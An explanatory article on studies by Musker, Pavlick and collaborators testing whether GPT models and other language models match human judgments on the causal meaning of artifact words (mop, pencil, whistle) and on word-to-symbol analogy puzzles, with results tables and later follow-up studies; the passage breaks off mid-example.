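# Musker, Pavlick and collaborators on analogy and word meaning in GPT models

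## Language models as subjects in psychological experiments

Psychologists often study reasoning by analogy with short puzzles. In this one, each word on the left goes with a string of letters on the right, and the last string is missing:

```
square    => C C C
rectangle => c c c
circle    => C C
oval      => ?
```

The answer is "c c". A rectangle is a stretched square, and its string is the square's string in lower case. An oval is a stretched circle, so it should get the circle's string in lower case. A "C" looks nothing like a square, so only the relation between the shapes carries over to the letters. In *Semantic Structure-Mapping in LLM and Human Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) compared Brown University students' answers to such puzzles with those of language models, which are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text.

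Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick had already run one such comparison, on lexical concepts, the meanings of words as a mind or a model represents them. Musker worked in Brown's departments of computer science and philosophy. Pavlick leads a laboratory there that studies how people and computational models manage language, reasoning and learning, and she is also a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Colby College's profile *Ellie Pavlick*. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023), Musker and Pavlick asked whether the two models treat words such as "mop" as HIPE theory predicts people do, by weighing what causes what. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs* (2024) added a third model and appeared in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's meeting in Rotterdam in July 2024. Alex Duchnowski, also of Brown, and Raphaël Millière, a philosopher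 of AI, joined them for the analogy study. Millière was then at Macquarie University in Sydney and moved to Oxford in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Raphaël Millière* page. The analogy study came out as a preprint in 2024 and in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2025, under the new title *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*.

### Instructions, memory and sampling

Because language models take in and produce text, an experiment with written questions and answers needs little change to run on one. Musker and Pavlick gave this as one reason for choosing theirs. The prompt, the text the experimenter gives the model, replaces the instruction sheet. In the analogy study, students and models got the same introduction, which described an experiment on "general reasoning abilities", announced some words with "drawings of each", and asked for only the last drawing. Musker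 and colleagues deliberately used the odd name "drawing" for strings like "c c". It hints that the right-hand side somehow depicts the left without mentioning analogy, so it gives away less of what the experiment is about.

A person halfway through a quiz remembers the earlier questions, but the models in these studies had only what the prompt contained, so the researchers added earlier questions and answers to the prompt as they went. Each analogy quiz had four questions. Students saw the correct answer after each of their responses, and the model's prompt likewise included each earlier question with its correct answer. In the word-meaning study, the prompt instead included the model's own earlier answers, right or wrong, since human participants would have remembered theirs. Seeing correct answers can help a subject learn the task during the quiz, whereas if a model sees only its own replies,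 one odd early reply may skew the later ones. Musker and Pavlick shuffled the order of their scenarios and averaged over the different orders, which guards against part of this problem.

Then there is chance. At each step a language model assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls the draw. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

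```
p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

As the temperature *T* approaches zero, the model comes to choose the highest-scoring token every time. At higher values, it chooses less likely tokens more often. Both studies used a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt could yield different answers on different runs. Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 each yes-or-no question ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as its probability of saying yes, because OpenAI, the model's developer, did not let users retrieve the probabilities themselves. With GPT-3 they could use both methods, which put the results in nearly the same order (the rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement).

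Ten runs of one model measure how much a single system's output varies, whereas the spread among students comes from differences between people. The runs are therefore not equivalent to ten participants, and a standard error on a model's score means something rather different from one on a human score, though the two can look alike on a chart.

The models date from 2022 to 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) and GPT-4 (the 14 March 2023 version), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 405B, and two smaller open models, Falcon-40B from the Technology Innovation Institute and Pythia-12B from EleutherAI. The analogy study tested all seven, and the word-meaning study tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B. Far stronger systems have since replaced these models, so their scores don't show what models can do now.

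### What a pass or a fail can show

Musker and Pavlick describe two kinds of argument for which such tests have been useful. One is that if people pass a test and a model fails it, the model probably lacks at least part of the mechanism people use. Their example is Allyson Ettinger's 2020 battery of tests for BERT, an early language model.

The other argument starts from a model's success and is more about the test than the model. If psychologists assume that nobody can pass a test without a certain capacity, and a system without that capacity passes, then passing does not prove that people have the capacity either. Linguists have had this argument over grammar. Some hold that children hear too little language to learn its rules from examples alone and must bring some knowledge with them, a position known as the poverty of the stimulus. When a neural network with no built-in grammar learns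 a rule from text, that rule is no longer good evidence for the position.

Musker and Pavlick suggest reading their study in this second way. Psychologists generally think experiments like the one with the mop presuppose that people's concepts depend on interacting with a physical world in which things serve purposes. A model trained only on text presumably has not interacted with such a world, so if it gives the same answers as people, those answers alone do not show that human concepts depend on such interaction.

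The argument assumes that the model lacks the capacity being tested. A critic could instead conclude that the training text contained enough about mops and floors for the model to acquire that capacity. For analogy, researchers can't start from this assumption, because they don't already agree on whether a language model can draw analogies. Musker and Pavlick therefore warn against treating a pass as a sign of "human-like" processing. They think a success has a clear meaning only in some cases, chiefly where everyone already accepts that the system lacks the capacity.

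Both arguments also assume that the score reflects the capacity, and often it does not. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms "competence" for having a capacity and "performance" for showing it on a given occasion, where attention, wording and typing mistakes can all interfere. One student in the analogy study explained the task perfectly, down to the formula "dog:puppy::cat:kitten", but got half the answers wrong. Another wrote "I thought it was fun" when asked what the task had involved, but got every answer right.

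Psychologists accept that a person can fail a task despite having the capacity it tests, and can succeed without having it. Musker and colleagues observe that researchers usually apply only the second point to language models, attributing a model's success to shallow tricks but treating its failure as evidence that it lacks the capacity. Yet a model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the capacity under test. For instance, GPT-3 could not competently use the seven-point rating scale from the original mop experiment, so its poor results on that scale are weak evidence about its understanding of mops. How far to excuse such failures is part of the dispute between *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) and *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis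 and Mitchell, 2025).

### Structure-mapping, Copycat and the choice of features

Judging whether a model draws analogies as people do requires an account of how people draw them. Most accounts start from two domains, which Robert French calls the source and the target in his review *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002). In his terms, a person carries a pattern from the familiar source to the target. In the puzzle about shapes, the words are the source and the strings are the target.

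The most influential account of analogy is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She argued that sharing many features is not enough to make an analogy good. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but that does not strengthen the analogy. Likewise, 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

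Gentner's theory turns on a distinction between kinds of statement. An attribute concerns one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation links two or more, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation links whole statements, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve. To understand "the hydrogen atom is like our solar system", a person first pairs the objects, sun with nucleus and planet with electron, and then follows three rules:

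1. Drop the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
2. Try to keep the relations. The electron revolves around the nucleus.
3. Among the relations, prefer those that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

The third rule explains a choice that the other two leave open. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, and both facts are relations, but people carry over only the one about mass. Unlike temperature, mass is connected to the rest of the system, because if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet.

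Gentner and Forbus (2025) also require that each object have only one partner and that partners play the same role in the relation. In their example, "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky," Fido is paired with Fluffy because both chase, and Fluffy with Squeaky because both are chased, even though Fluffy the cat appears in both sentences and is a perfect match for herself. Gentner, Forbus and their collaborators have built these rules into a computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which dates from 1986 and is still in use.

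The shape puzzle only partly fits this account. Square to rectangle is a stretch, while "C C C" to "c c c" is a change of case. These relations are different, so the solver has to see both as something like "the altered version of" before there is anything identical to align. Structure-mapping theory allows for some recoding of this kind, though someone or something still has to come up with it. For example, people told that Fido raced around after Fluffy and that Mary, likewise, repeatedly texted Fred may recode both events as pursuit.

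Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that researchers wrote the descriptions of the solar system and the atom by hand for the analogy programs of the time, and naturally included the facts that mattered. Once "attracts" and "revolves around" appear in both descriptions, most of the thinking has been done. They argued that theorists cannot leave this stage to a separate "representation module" that delivers finished descriptions, because people build the description and find the mapping together, and each step shapes the other.

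Their model of how this might work was Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter that solves problems such as "If abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) describes how Copycat works while criticizing it. The program starts with little more than the letters. Small rules, firing partly at random, search for groups such as "aa", sequences, correspondences between the strings, and a rule that would explain the change. Copycat can come to treat "cc" as a single unit corresponding to the "c" in abc, and answer aabbdd. If it gets stuck, it can discard part of its description and build another. It can also let one concept "slip" into a related one, so that the rising sequence abc matches the falling sequence cba.

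Forbus and colleagues replied that the designers of Copycat had also done much of the work by hand. They had fixed in advance which concepts could slip into which, and how easily, and the program could not go beyond that list or learn from the problems it solved. It also could not connect two different domains, because its only domain was the alphabet. These criticisms of Copycat are fair, but they don't answer the original complaint, which doesn't depend on Copycat. The complaint has less force against the Structure-Mapping Engine today than it had in 1992, because for the past two decades, according to Gentner and Forbus, most of the engine's input has come from other systems that process language or images.

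Both camps accept that people change how they describe a thing to suit the comparison at hand, which researchers call re-representation. A dog is a mammal, a four-legged animal and a pet, and which description people use depends on what they are comparing it with. Forbus and colleagues cite a visual case in which people compared an ambiguous drawing of a creature with one that clearly had three prongs and said that both had three. When they compared the same drawing with a four-pronged creature, they said that both had four.

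Musker and colleagues argue that no existing theory covers both re-representation and everyday concepts. Copycat re-represents only strings of letters, and the newer models that handle real-world concepts do not re-represent them. Some of the puzzles in the analogy study require both. In one, "chicken" is paired with two exclamation marks, "ant" with six, and "dog" with four asterisks, and the solver must decide what goes with "human". The answer is two asterisks, because the number of symbols gives the number of legs and the exclamation mark stands for animals that lay eggs. The solver has to work out from the strings that these properties matter and that others, such as dogs being pets, do not.

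## Word meaning as a model of causes: the mop, pencil and whistle experiments

The meaning of a word can be pictured as a web of associations. "Skunk" goes with a white stripe and a bad smell, "raccoon" with a black mask and a ringed tail. A model that learns from text should pick up this kind of meaning easily, since associated words tend to occur together. Earlier tests had found that models do link common objects with the right properties and uses. People's concepts seem to contain more than associations. In the psychologist Frank Keil's 1989 work, people judged that a raccoon was still a raccoon after surgery had made it look and behave like a skunk. Nearly every association then points to "skunk", so people who still say "raccoon" are going by how the animal came to look that way, not by its appearance.

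Musker and Pavlick use the raccoon to introduce theories in which a concept is part of a causal model, a graph of which factors cause which others. The theory they tested, HIPE (history, intention, physical structure and events), concerns artifacts rather than animals. Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman tested it on people in 2004.

### HIPE theory and screening off

According to HIPE theory, people judge whether something works as a mop by means of a graph like this:

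```
design history -> physical structure --+

+--> outcome
user's goal    -> user's action -------+
```

In the mop example, Jane wants to wipe up a spill, so she fixes cloth to a stick. John wants the floor dry, so he presses the cloth against the water. The object's structure and John's action are proximal causes, which produce the outcome directly. The object's design history and John's goal are distal causes, which affect the outcome through the structure and the action.

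If you already know that the object is thick cloth on a stick, and that John pressed the cloth against the water, then hearing why Jane made it tells you little more about whether the floor got dry. Psychologists call this screening off. In its strict form it is a conditional independence:

```
P(outcome | structure, action, history, goal) = P(outcome | structure, action)
```

The equation assumes a full description of the structure and the action. If a story doesn't say whether the cloth is absorbent, readers may infer that it is because Jane made the object to wipe up water. HIPE theory allows for such inferences, so a small effect of history or goal does not refute it. The rival historical view gives most of the weight to the maker's intention and treats structure and use as secondary.

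### One story in five versions

Chaigneau and his colleagues wrote a baseline story for each of three objects, and then four versions that each spoil one factor. These are the versions for the mop:

| Version | What happens |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Jane makes an object for wiping up a spill, a bundle of thick cloth on a four-foot stick. John, looking for something to wipe up a spill, presses the cloth end against the water. |
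| Spoiled history | While Jane is clearing the attic, the cloth catches on the stick by accident, and the two fall to the floor together without her noticing. |
| Spoiled goal | John is looking for something to eat and picks the object up absent-mindedly. |
| Spoiled action | John holds the object upside down and presses the bare wood against the water. |
| Spoiled structure | The bundle consists of plastic bags. |

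People then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that John had wiped up the spill (the causal question), how well the story illustrated the function of a mop, and how appropriate it was to call the object a mop. In the pencil stories the object is a lightly burned stick, and in the whistle stories it is a seashell with a broken tip.

HIPE theory predicts that bad structure will lower the ratings more than bad history, and bad action more than a bad goal. A reader who relied on surface wording would struggle to produce this pattern. In the mop story, just changing "thick cloth" to "plastic bags" (the structure version) has to lower the ratings more than replacing the first five sentences (the history version).

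### Experiment 1

Musker and Pavlick prepared the models much as they had prepared people. The prompt opened with about 900 words of instructions and examples. In the practice stories, Jane's small child John does something such as staining her new outfit with a permanent marker, and the question is whether she will be angry with him. Worked examples about a gardening fork and a clothes hanger followed, then the baseline story and its four spoiled versions. The models answered each question ten times, either on the seven-point scale or with yes or no.

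GPT-4 came closest to people. The rank correlation between its answers and theirs was 0.92 on the scale and 0.88 with yes or no. GPT-3 reached 0.67 and 0.81, and Falcon-40B 0.74 and 0.62. For the causal question on the seven-point scale, averaged over the three objects, each spoiled factor lowered the rating by this much:

| | History | Goal | Action | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
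| GPT-4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-40B | −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Proximal causes had a large effect on the ratings of both people and GPT-4, while distal causes had only a small one. GPT-3's rating fell by 4 points when the mop was made by accident, but by only 2.7 when it was made of plastic bags or had an equivalent defect. Falcon-40B's rating barely changed when the structure was bad and rose slightly when the history was bad.

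On the naming question, by contrast, bad structure lowered people's ratings by 2.7 points and bad action by only 1.1. The graph does not predict so large a gap between two proximal causes, but it makes sense, because a bowl is still a bowl when someone eats soup with it as if it were a spoon, but not after someone flattens it. GPT-4's ratings shifted the same way, dropping by 2.5 for structure and 1.7 for action. In GPT-3's yes-or-no answers, bad action had the largest negative effect on naming, as it had on the other two questions.

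GPT-3 seems not to have distinguished the causal, function and naming questions very well, since its answers to every pair of them correlated at 0.89 or higher. People's answers to the causal and function questions correlated at 0.99, but their answers to the causal and naming questions correlated at only 0.64. For GPT-4 with yes-or-no answers, the figures were 0.95 and 0.58. A model that treats "is this a mop?" as roughly the same question as "did this wipe up the spill?" will fail to classify a mop as a mop when a clumsy user doesn't wipe up the spill with it.

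When Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-3 plain questions about the three objects, it got 13 of 15 right, including that a mop made of unabsorbent material would not work, so ignorance of the objects does not explain its trouble with the stories. They also presented the stories in five other ways, such as shortening them to about 50 words, allowing "maybe" as an answer, or asking for a ranking. The correlations with people's responses then fell to between 0.28 and 0.50. These lower correlations strengthen the negative result and also show how much a single model's score can change with the prompt.

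### What changed between 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Musker and Pavlick reported "no evidence" that GPT-3 encodes the causal structure of HIPE theory. The 2024 version reports only that there is no clear evidence of this for GPT-3 or Falcon-40B. The softer wording reflects the data in that version.

The theory makes six predictions, two for each of three questions. On the seven-point scale, GPT-3 matched all three predictions comparing action with goal and none of the three comparing structure with history, so it wasn't guessing. It put history above structure, as the historical view would predict, but it handled the scale so poorly that this may mean little. When asked for a yes or no, it matched five predictions based on its sampled answers and four based on the probabilities it assigned to "yes".

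Five out of six is weak evidence. Someone flipping a coin for each comparison would get at least five right with probability

```
(6 + 1) / 2^6 = 7/64, or about 11%
```

and at least four right about a third of the time. Even these figures are generous, because the six comparisons reuse the same stories and are not independent. GPT-4's yes-or-no answers also satisfy only five of the six predictions, since neither goal nor action had any effect on the name. The case for separating GPT-4 from GPT-3 therefore has to rest on the size and pattern of the effects.

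Falcon-40B did better by this count than either of them, agreeing in 12 of 12 comparisons across the two formats. But it failed Experiment 2, which keeps the proximal causes intact and compromises the history, the goal, or both. People's ratings fall a little when one of these is compromised and further when both are. GPT-4 and GPT-3 reproduced all five differences that Musker and Pavlick tested. Falcon-40B reproduced none of them significantly, and one of its differences went in the wrong direction. The tests used repeated answers about the same three objects, so they rule out sampling noise but don't show whether the results would hold for other objects.

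GPT-3's success in Experiment 2, which was new in the 2024 version, is weaker evidence than it seems. Experiment 1 tests whether distal causes matter little, and Experiment 2 tests whether they matter at all. A model that gives them far too much weight will fail Experiment 1 and easily pass Experiment 2, and GPT-3 had already given a bad history too much weight. Only GPT-4 matched people in both experiments.

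### From the answers to a causal model

Musker and Pavlick say they found evidence that GPT-4 encodes HIPE's graph. The model's behavior is consistent with that claim but, for several reasons, does not establish it.

They tested only three objects, and averaged over them, because no comparable human data existed for others. The stories had been in print since 2004, so GPT-4's training data may have included them or discussions of them, which nobody outside OpenAI can easily check. They did not look inside a model for anything that corresponds to the graph in either version of the study.

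The stories also have flaws. In the whistle story with the spoiled action, John whispers his dog's name into the shell instead of blowing. This is supposed to fail, but a dog may well come to its name, and GPT-3 answered that it would. When Musker and Pavlick changed the name to a random word, GPT-3 changed its answer. They kept the original story in their results for comparison. A second flaw affects all three objects. The versions with a spoiled history still say that John saw "the object that Jane had made", although in them Jane made nothing on purpose. A careful reader might take this as a hint that she did, and so give the spoiled history less weight. That would push both people and models toward the theory's prediction.

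A deeper problem is that the causal question requires so little of the graph. Anyone who knows that plastic bags don't soak up water can tell that the floor stayed wet, without representing how an object's design history leads to its structure. Neither the story nor the question contains the word "mop". The question tests knowledge of the physical world, which may or may not be part of a word's meaning. The naming question bears most directly on word meaning, but people's answers to it depart from the simple graph. GPT-4's agreement with people on that question is impressive, but it is stronger evidence that GPT-4 uses "mop" as people do than that HIPE theory explains how the word is used.

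### Later tests with new objects

Some later work addresses the worry about three old stories. In *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new questions about replacing a missing tool. For example, you have to carry water but have no glass. The options include a plate and a fork, which are associated with glasses but won't work, and a swimming cap, which is unrelated to glasses but can serve the same function.

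The 100 people in the study chose correctly 85.8% of the time, compared with 38.7% for GPT-3.5 and 74.5% for GPT-4o across all settings. GPT-4o reached 85.0% with a chain-of-thought prompt that told it to assess each option before choosing. GPT-3.5 wrote that a swimming cap is "designed to keep water out rather than hold it in", so it identified the relevant property but missed that the cap could also hold water in. GPT-4o proposed inverting the cap to make a container. Using new questions makes it less likely that the models simply recalled published stimuli, although Gjerde and colleagues concede that with so much training text they can't be sure any task is new.

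In 2026 two groups made the tests harder. In *AFFORDANCE20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid the object's name. A model sees eight possible uses, such as piercing or conducting heat, and may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface before choosing the right use. People succeeded in 64.2% of games, and the best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 45.9%. When the researchers named the object and asked for its use, the models scored between 54.6% and 75.6% on the same items. They conclude that earlier tests had let models recall what a knife is for without reasoning from its edge. The comparison is imperfect because naming the object also removes the need to think up good questions.

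The mop stories fall somewhere between these two conditions. They describe the object's parts without naming it, but they also state every property that matters. GPT-4 had to recognize that plastic bags were a problem, but it did not have to consider, unprompted, what the bundle was made of.

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) asks for more detail than a multiple-choice answer gives. Models must pick an object for an unusual job and the part of it that would do the work, such as the tip of a key for cutting open a box. On average, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time, but the right object and part only 19% of the time. GPT-5.2 generated the tasks and the official answers, so some of the errors may be sensible alternatives. Even so, the gap suggests that a model can pick a useful object without fully capturing what makes it useful. In the mop story, the equivalent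 mistake would be to choose the mop without distinguishing which end touches the floor. GPT-4 did not make that mistake with three very familiar objects.

The closest successor to the question about causal graphs involves no household objects. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on stories in which two independent causes, C₁ and C₂, can each bring about an effect E. In some versions they replaced the names of the causes with random strings of characters, so that knowledge of the world could not help. They then fitted each model's probability judgments with one small formula:

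```
P(E | C1, C2) = 1 - (1 - b) × (1 - m1)^C1 × (1 - m2)^C2
```

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the causes, and *b* accounts for everything the story leaves out. If a subject reasons with a single graph, the parameters that fit its answers to ten kinds of question should also predict its answers to the eleventh. This test is stricter than checking whether six comparisons come out in the right order, and several models did as well as the students or better, particularly with chain-of-thought prompts.

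The students broke one of the graph's rules. When they had no information about the effect, learning that one cause was present changed their estimate of the other, although the two were independent. Most of the models followed the rule. In the mop experiment, people let distal causes matter slightly more than strict screening off permits, and GPT-4 reached 0.92 partly by doing the same. If that experiment were rerun today, a newer model might match people less closely because it reasoned better about causes and screened off the distal ones completely.

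### Success without physical grounding

Some psychologists hold that concepts are grounded in experience of a physical world. Barsalou, one of the three psychologists behind the 2004 experiments, has argued for a strong form of this view, in which even abstract concepts rest on simulations of physical and inner experience. Musker and Pavlick think GPT-4's success suggests that human-like answers to the mop stories do not prove such grounding.

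The argument is logically hard to resist, though modest. The 2004 experiments varied the causes in a story but not how much experience the participants had of handling mops, so the results could not have separated people who learned about absorbent cloth by touching it from people who had only read about it. GPT-4 makes this existing gap in the evidence easier to see.

The premise that GPT-4 lacks grounding is more doubtful. If GPT-4 learned enough about mops from people's writing, one could say that it has a grounded concept at second hand. One could also say that it has a causal model without grounding. In that case, the test still detects what Chaigneau and his colleagues designed it to detect, and only the assumption about where causal models come from is wrong. The ratings don't favor either description.

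The result also doesn't show that people could do without grounding. In the study by Gjerde and colleagues, 65% of participants said they had solved the tool problems by picturing the objects, and 23% said they had reasoned about properties. GPT-4o's written reasoning went through the properties of one object at a time, and its score was within a point of theirs. Neither people's reports nor a model's written reasoning is a reliable record of how they reached an answer, but it would not be surprising if people and the model had both chosen the swimming cap through quite different processes.

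## Analogies from words to symbols: the experiments and their results

The mop stories could show that a model's answers agreed with people's, but little about how either reached them. The analogy puzzles are better suited to studying how, because Musker and colleagues made up the strings and could change a puzzle so that one way of solving it no longer worked. In Study 1, the strings mirror relations between words, such as "square" and "rectangle". In Study 2, they encode properties of what the words name, such as how many legs an animal has.

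### The quizzes and the students

Each quiz in Study 1 paired four sets of words with four kinds of string, and each set and each kind came up once. The shapes could therefore appear with upper- and lower-case letters in one quiz and with something quite different in another:

```
square    => E K C
rectangle => E % K % C
circle    => C K E
oval      => ?
```

The answer is "C % K % E". Stretching a shape puts percent signs between its letters.

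The participants were 194 Brown students, mostly undergraduates, with 132 in Study 1 and 62 in Study 2. Each took one quiz in person for $10. The models answered each question five times. The score was the reference match, the share of answers identical to the one the experimenters intended, so typing errors counted as wrong. In 11 answers, students included the ">" or "=>" that separates a word from its string. All 11 involved the same kind of string and made up about a tenth of the answers for that kind.

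Musker and colleagues had earlier recruited a group online for $1.50 each, and this group scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the students in all but one condition of Study 1. The students had more reason to try hard, since they earned more and a researcher was present, and a selective university had admitted them for their academic ability. In the basic version of the task, the students matched the reference 89% of the time. The best models matched it about 80% of the time, roughly where the online group would fall, so whether a model has reached "human level" on these puzzles depends on which group it is compared with.

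### Study 1: relations between words

Musker and colleagues varied the basic puzzle to see what solvers rely on. "RHS" stands for the right-hand side, where the strings are.

| Condition | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | square => C C C, rectangle => c c c, circle => C C, oval => ? | The basic task |
| Permuted Pairs | rectangle => c c c, circle => C C, square => C C C, oval => ? | Reliance on the order of the rows |
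| Distracted | Defaults with an extra row, pillow => A P, in the middle | Skipping an irrelevant row |
| Only RHS | C C C, c c c, C C, ? | Whether the strings are enough by themselves |
| Randoms | banana => C C C, fireplace => c c c, bean => C C, plug => ? | Setting useless words aside |
| Random Finals | square => C C C, rectangle => c c c, circle => C C, lime => ? | The pull of words that look useful until the last one |
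| 2×n | The clothing puzzle below | Whether the solver can use the words |

Two more conditions shuffled the order of the questions within a quiz and the order of the rows in Randoms.

The Only RHS condition exposes a weakness in the basic task. The strings come in two lengths and two cases, three of the four combinations are already there, and anyone can supply the fourth without reading a word. A good score in Defaults is therefore poor evidence that a solver has connected the words to the strings. Musker and colleagues added the 2×n condition to close this loophole:

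```
pants => H # H
glove => X # X
torso => V
foot  => Z
head  => M
shirt => V # V
hat   => ?
```

The only complete pair, torso and shirt, shows that a body part gets one letter and the garment worn on it gets that letter twice with "#" in between. A hat goes on a head and the head is "M", so the answer is "M # M".

A solver who looked only at the strings would find four without a partner: "H # H", "X # X", "Z" and "M". Each suggests a completion (H, X, Z # Z or M # M), and nothing on the right favors one over the others, so the solver would be correct 25% of the time. Knowing that a hat is clothing rules out the single letters and raises the chance to 50%. To do better, the solver has to connect the hat with the head.

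These are the reference matches for people and the two models that Musker and colleagues analyzed most closely, back-calculated from their regression results. "Randoms" includes the version with shuffled rows.

| | People | Claude 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Permuted Pairs | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Only RHS | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Randoms | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
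| Random Finals | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 2×n | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

In Defaults, Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 405B did not differ significantly from people, and Llama 405B scored the same as GPT-4. The other models scored much lower, with Claude 2 at about 0.6, GPT-3 at 0.5, Falcon-40B at 0.1 and Pythia-12B at zero.

Reordering the rows made almost no difference to people, but the two models lost about a quarter or more of their correct answers. Llama's score fell further, to 0.39. In the usual order, a solver can apply the change between the first two strings to the third. This method fails when the rows are in the order rectangle, circle, square, oval. The step from "c c c" to "C C" capitalizes the letters and drops one, and doing that to "C C C" gives "C C" again, but the correct answer is "c c". It is unknown whether the models used this method, but their scores suggest that they depended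 on position in some way. Lewis and Mitchell found a related weakness in GPT models on analogies between stories, where the order of the answer options affected the models' choices but not people's.

The extra row in the Distracted condition lowered people's scores by about 0.25, roughly as much as it lowered those of Claude 3 and GPT-4. One student described looking for the pair that resembled the unfinished one, as "red" and "pink" resemble "cat" and "kitten". That strategy should work despite an unrelated word such as "pillow", but evidently not everyone used it or used it well.

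Unrelated words produced the widest gap between people and models. Replacing the shapes with a banana, a fireplace, a bean and a plug lowered people's scores by about 0.15 compared with Defaults. Claude 3's score fell by about 0.5, while GPT-4's fell by 0.6 with the rows in their usual order and by 0.4 with the rows shuffled. Llama's score fell to 0.16. Yet Claude 3 and GPT-4 could complete the same kinds of strings when there were no words. Musker and colleagues conclude that people notice when the words are useless and fall back on the strings, whereas the models could use this strategy but don't switch to it.

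People also did much worse when only the last word was unrelated (the Only RHS condition). The first three words are shapes, which suggests that the words matter, but the solver then has to produce the drawing of a lime. Musker and colleagues put the human drop at about 0.5, but their regression results imply about 0.37. They also concede that an answer other than "c c" is not unreasonable, since a lime is not an oval. This was the only condition in which the online group scored slightly higher than the students, which would make sense if the students were paying more attention to the words.

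In the 2×n condition, Claude 3 did as well as people, while GPT-4 and Llama scored about a third, close to the 25% baseline. Someone guessing among the four completions would get at least GPT-4's 13 out of 40 about 18% of the time. GPT-4 seems to have been sensitive to the words but unable to use them reliably. Unrelated words sharply lowered its score, which they should not have done if it was ignoring the words and only completing the strings. The clothing puzzle is also longer than the others and has many gaps, which may have caused some of the trouble. Claude 3's result is the best evidence in Study 1 that any of these models could carry a relation from words to strings.

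Claude 3 made different mistakes from people, however. Musker and colleagues sorted the answers that missed the reference in Study 1:

| | Copied an earlier string | Right characters, wrong order | Wrong combination of characters | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 2% | 56% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 3% | 50% | 23% |
| Claude 3 | 4% | 5% | 28% | 64% |

Answers in the last column contain characters found in none of the three strings the solver was meant to use, though some of these characters came from a distractor row. GPT-4's mistakes looked much like people's, while most of Claude 3's contained such characters, even though it was the model that did about as well as people on the clothing puzzle. These figures pool all the conditions, and the models made most of their mistakes in different conditions from people, so part of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

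### Study 2: properties of words

In Study 1 the solver needs to know how the words relate to one another, but no string says anything about a square as such. In Study 2 each string describes its word:

```
horse   => * * * *
cat     => * * * *
ant     => ! ! ! ! ! !
bee     => ! ! ! ! ! !
chicken => ! !
spider  => ! ! ! ! ! ! ! !
dog     => * * * *
human   => ?
```

This is the full version of the earlier puzzle about legs and egg-laying. The asterisks could equally mark mammals. The reference answer, "* *", appears in no earlier row, so the solver has to infer the answer's length from one property and its symbol from another.

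This puzzle belongs to the hardest of four conditions, which differ in whether the strings encode one property or two and whether a number is among them:

| Condition | Example | People | Claude 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorial | Mammals get `*`, other animals `!` | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Multi-Attribute | The symbol gives a relative's sex, the length the generation: brother => `! ! !`, sister => `* * *` | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
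| Numeric | One asterisk per leg: bee => `* * * * * *` | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Numeric Multi-Attribute | Legs and mammals, as above | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Claude 3 did not differ significantly from people in any of the four conditions. GPT-4 did significantly better than people on puzzles like the one about relatives and significantly worse in both numeric conditions. Musker and colleagues attribute the worse results to trouble with counting. The puzzle about relatives also has strings of different lengths, but the solver can copy the brother's string and swap the symbol. The answer for "bee" is six asterisks, and no other animal in that puzzle has six legs, so the solver has no string of the right length to copy. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because the solver could copy the length for "human" from "chicken", and GPT-4 did almost as badly in that condition.

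Adding a second property made the task harder for people, whose score fell from 0.73 on Categorial to 0.45 on Multi-Attribute. Neither model's score fell significantly. Musker and colleagues suggest that the second property may have helped the models by making it more obvious that the strings encode something about the words. They don't take the result as proof that models combine properties more easily than people do.

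Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been perfectly sensible. This is the example that Musker and colleagues print for the Categorial condition:

```
chicken => !
spider  => !
cat     => *
horse   => *
ant     => !
dog     => *
bee     => !
human   => ?
```

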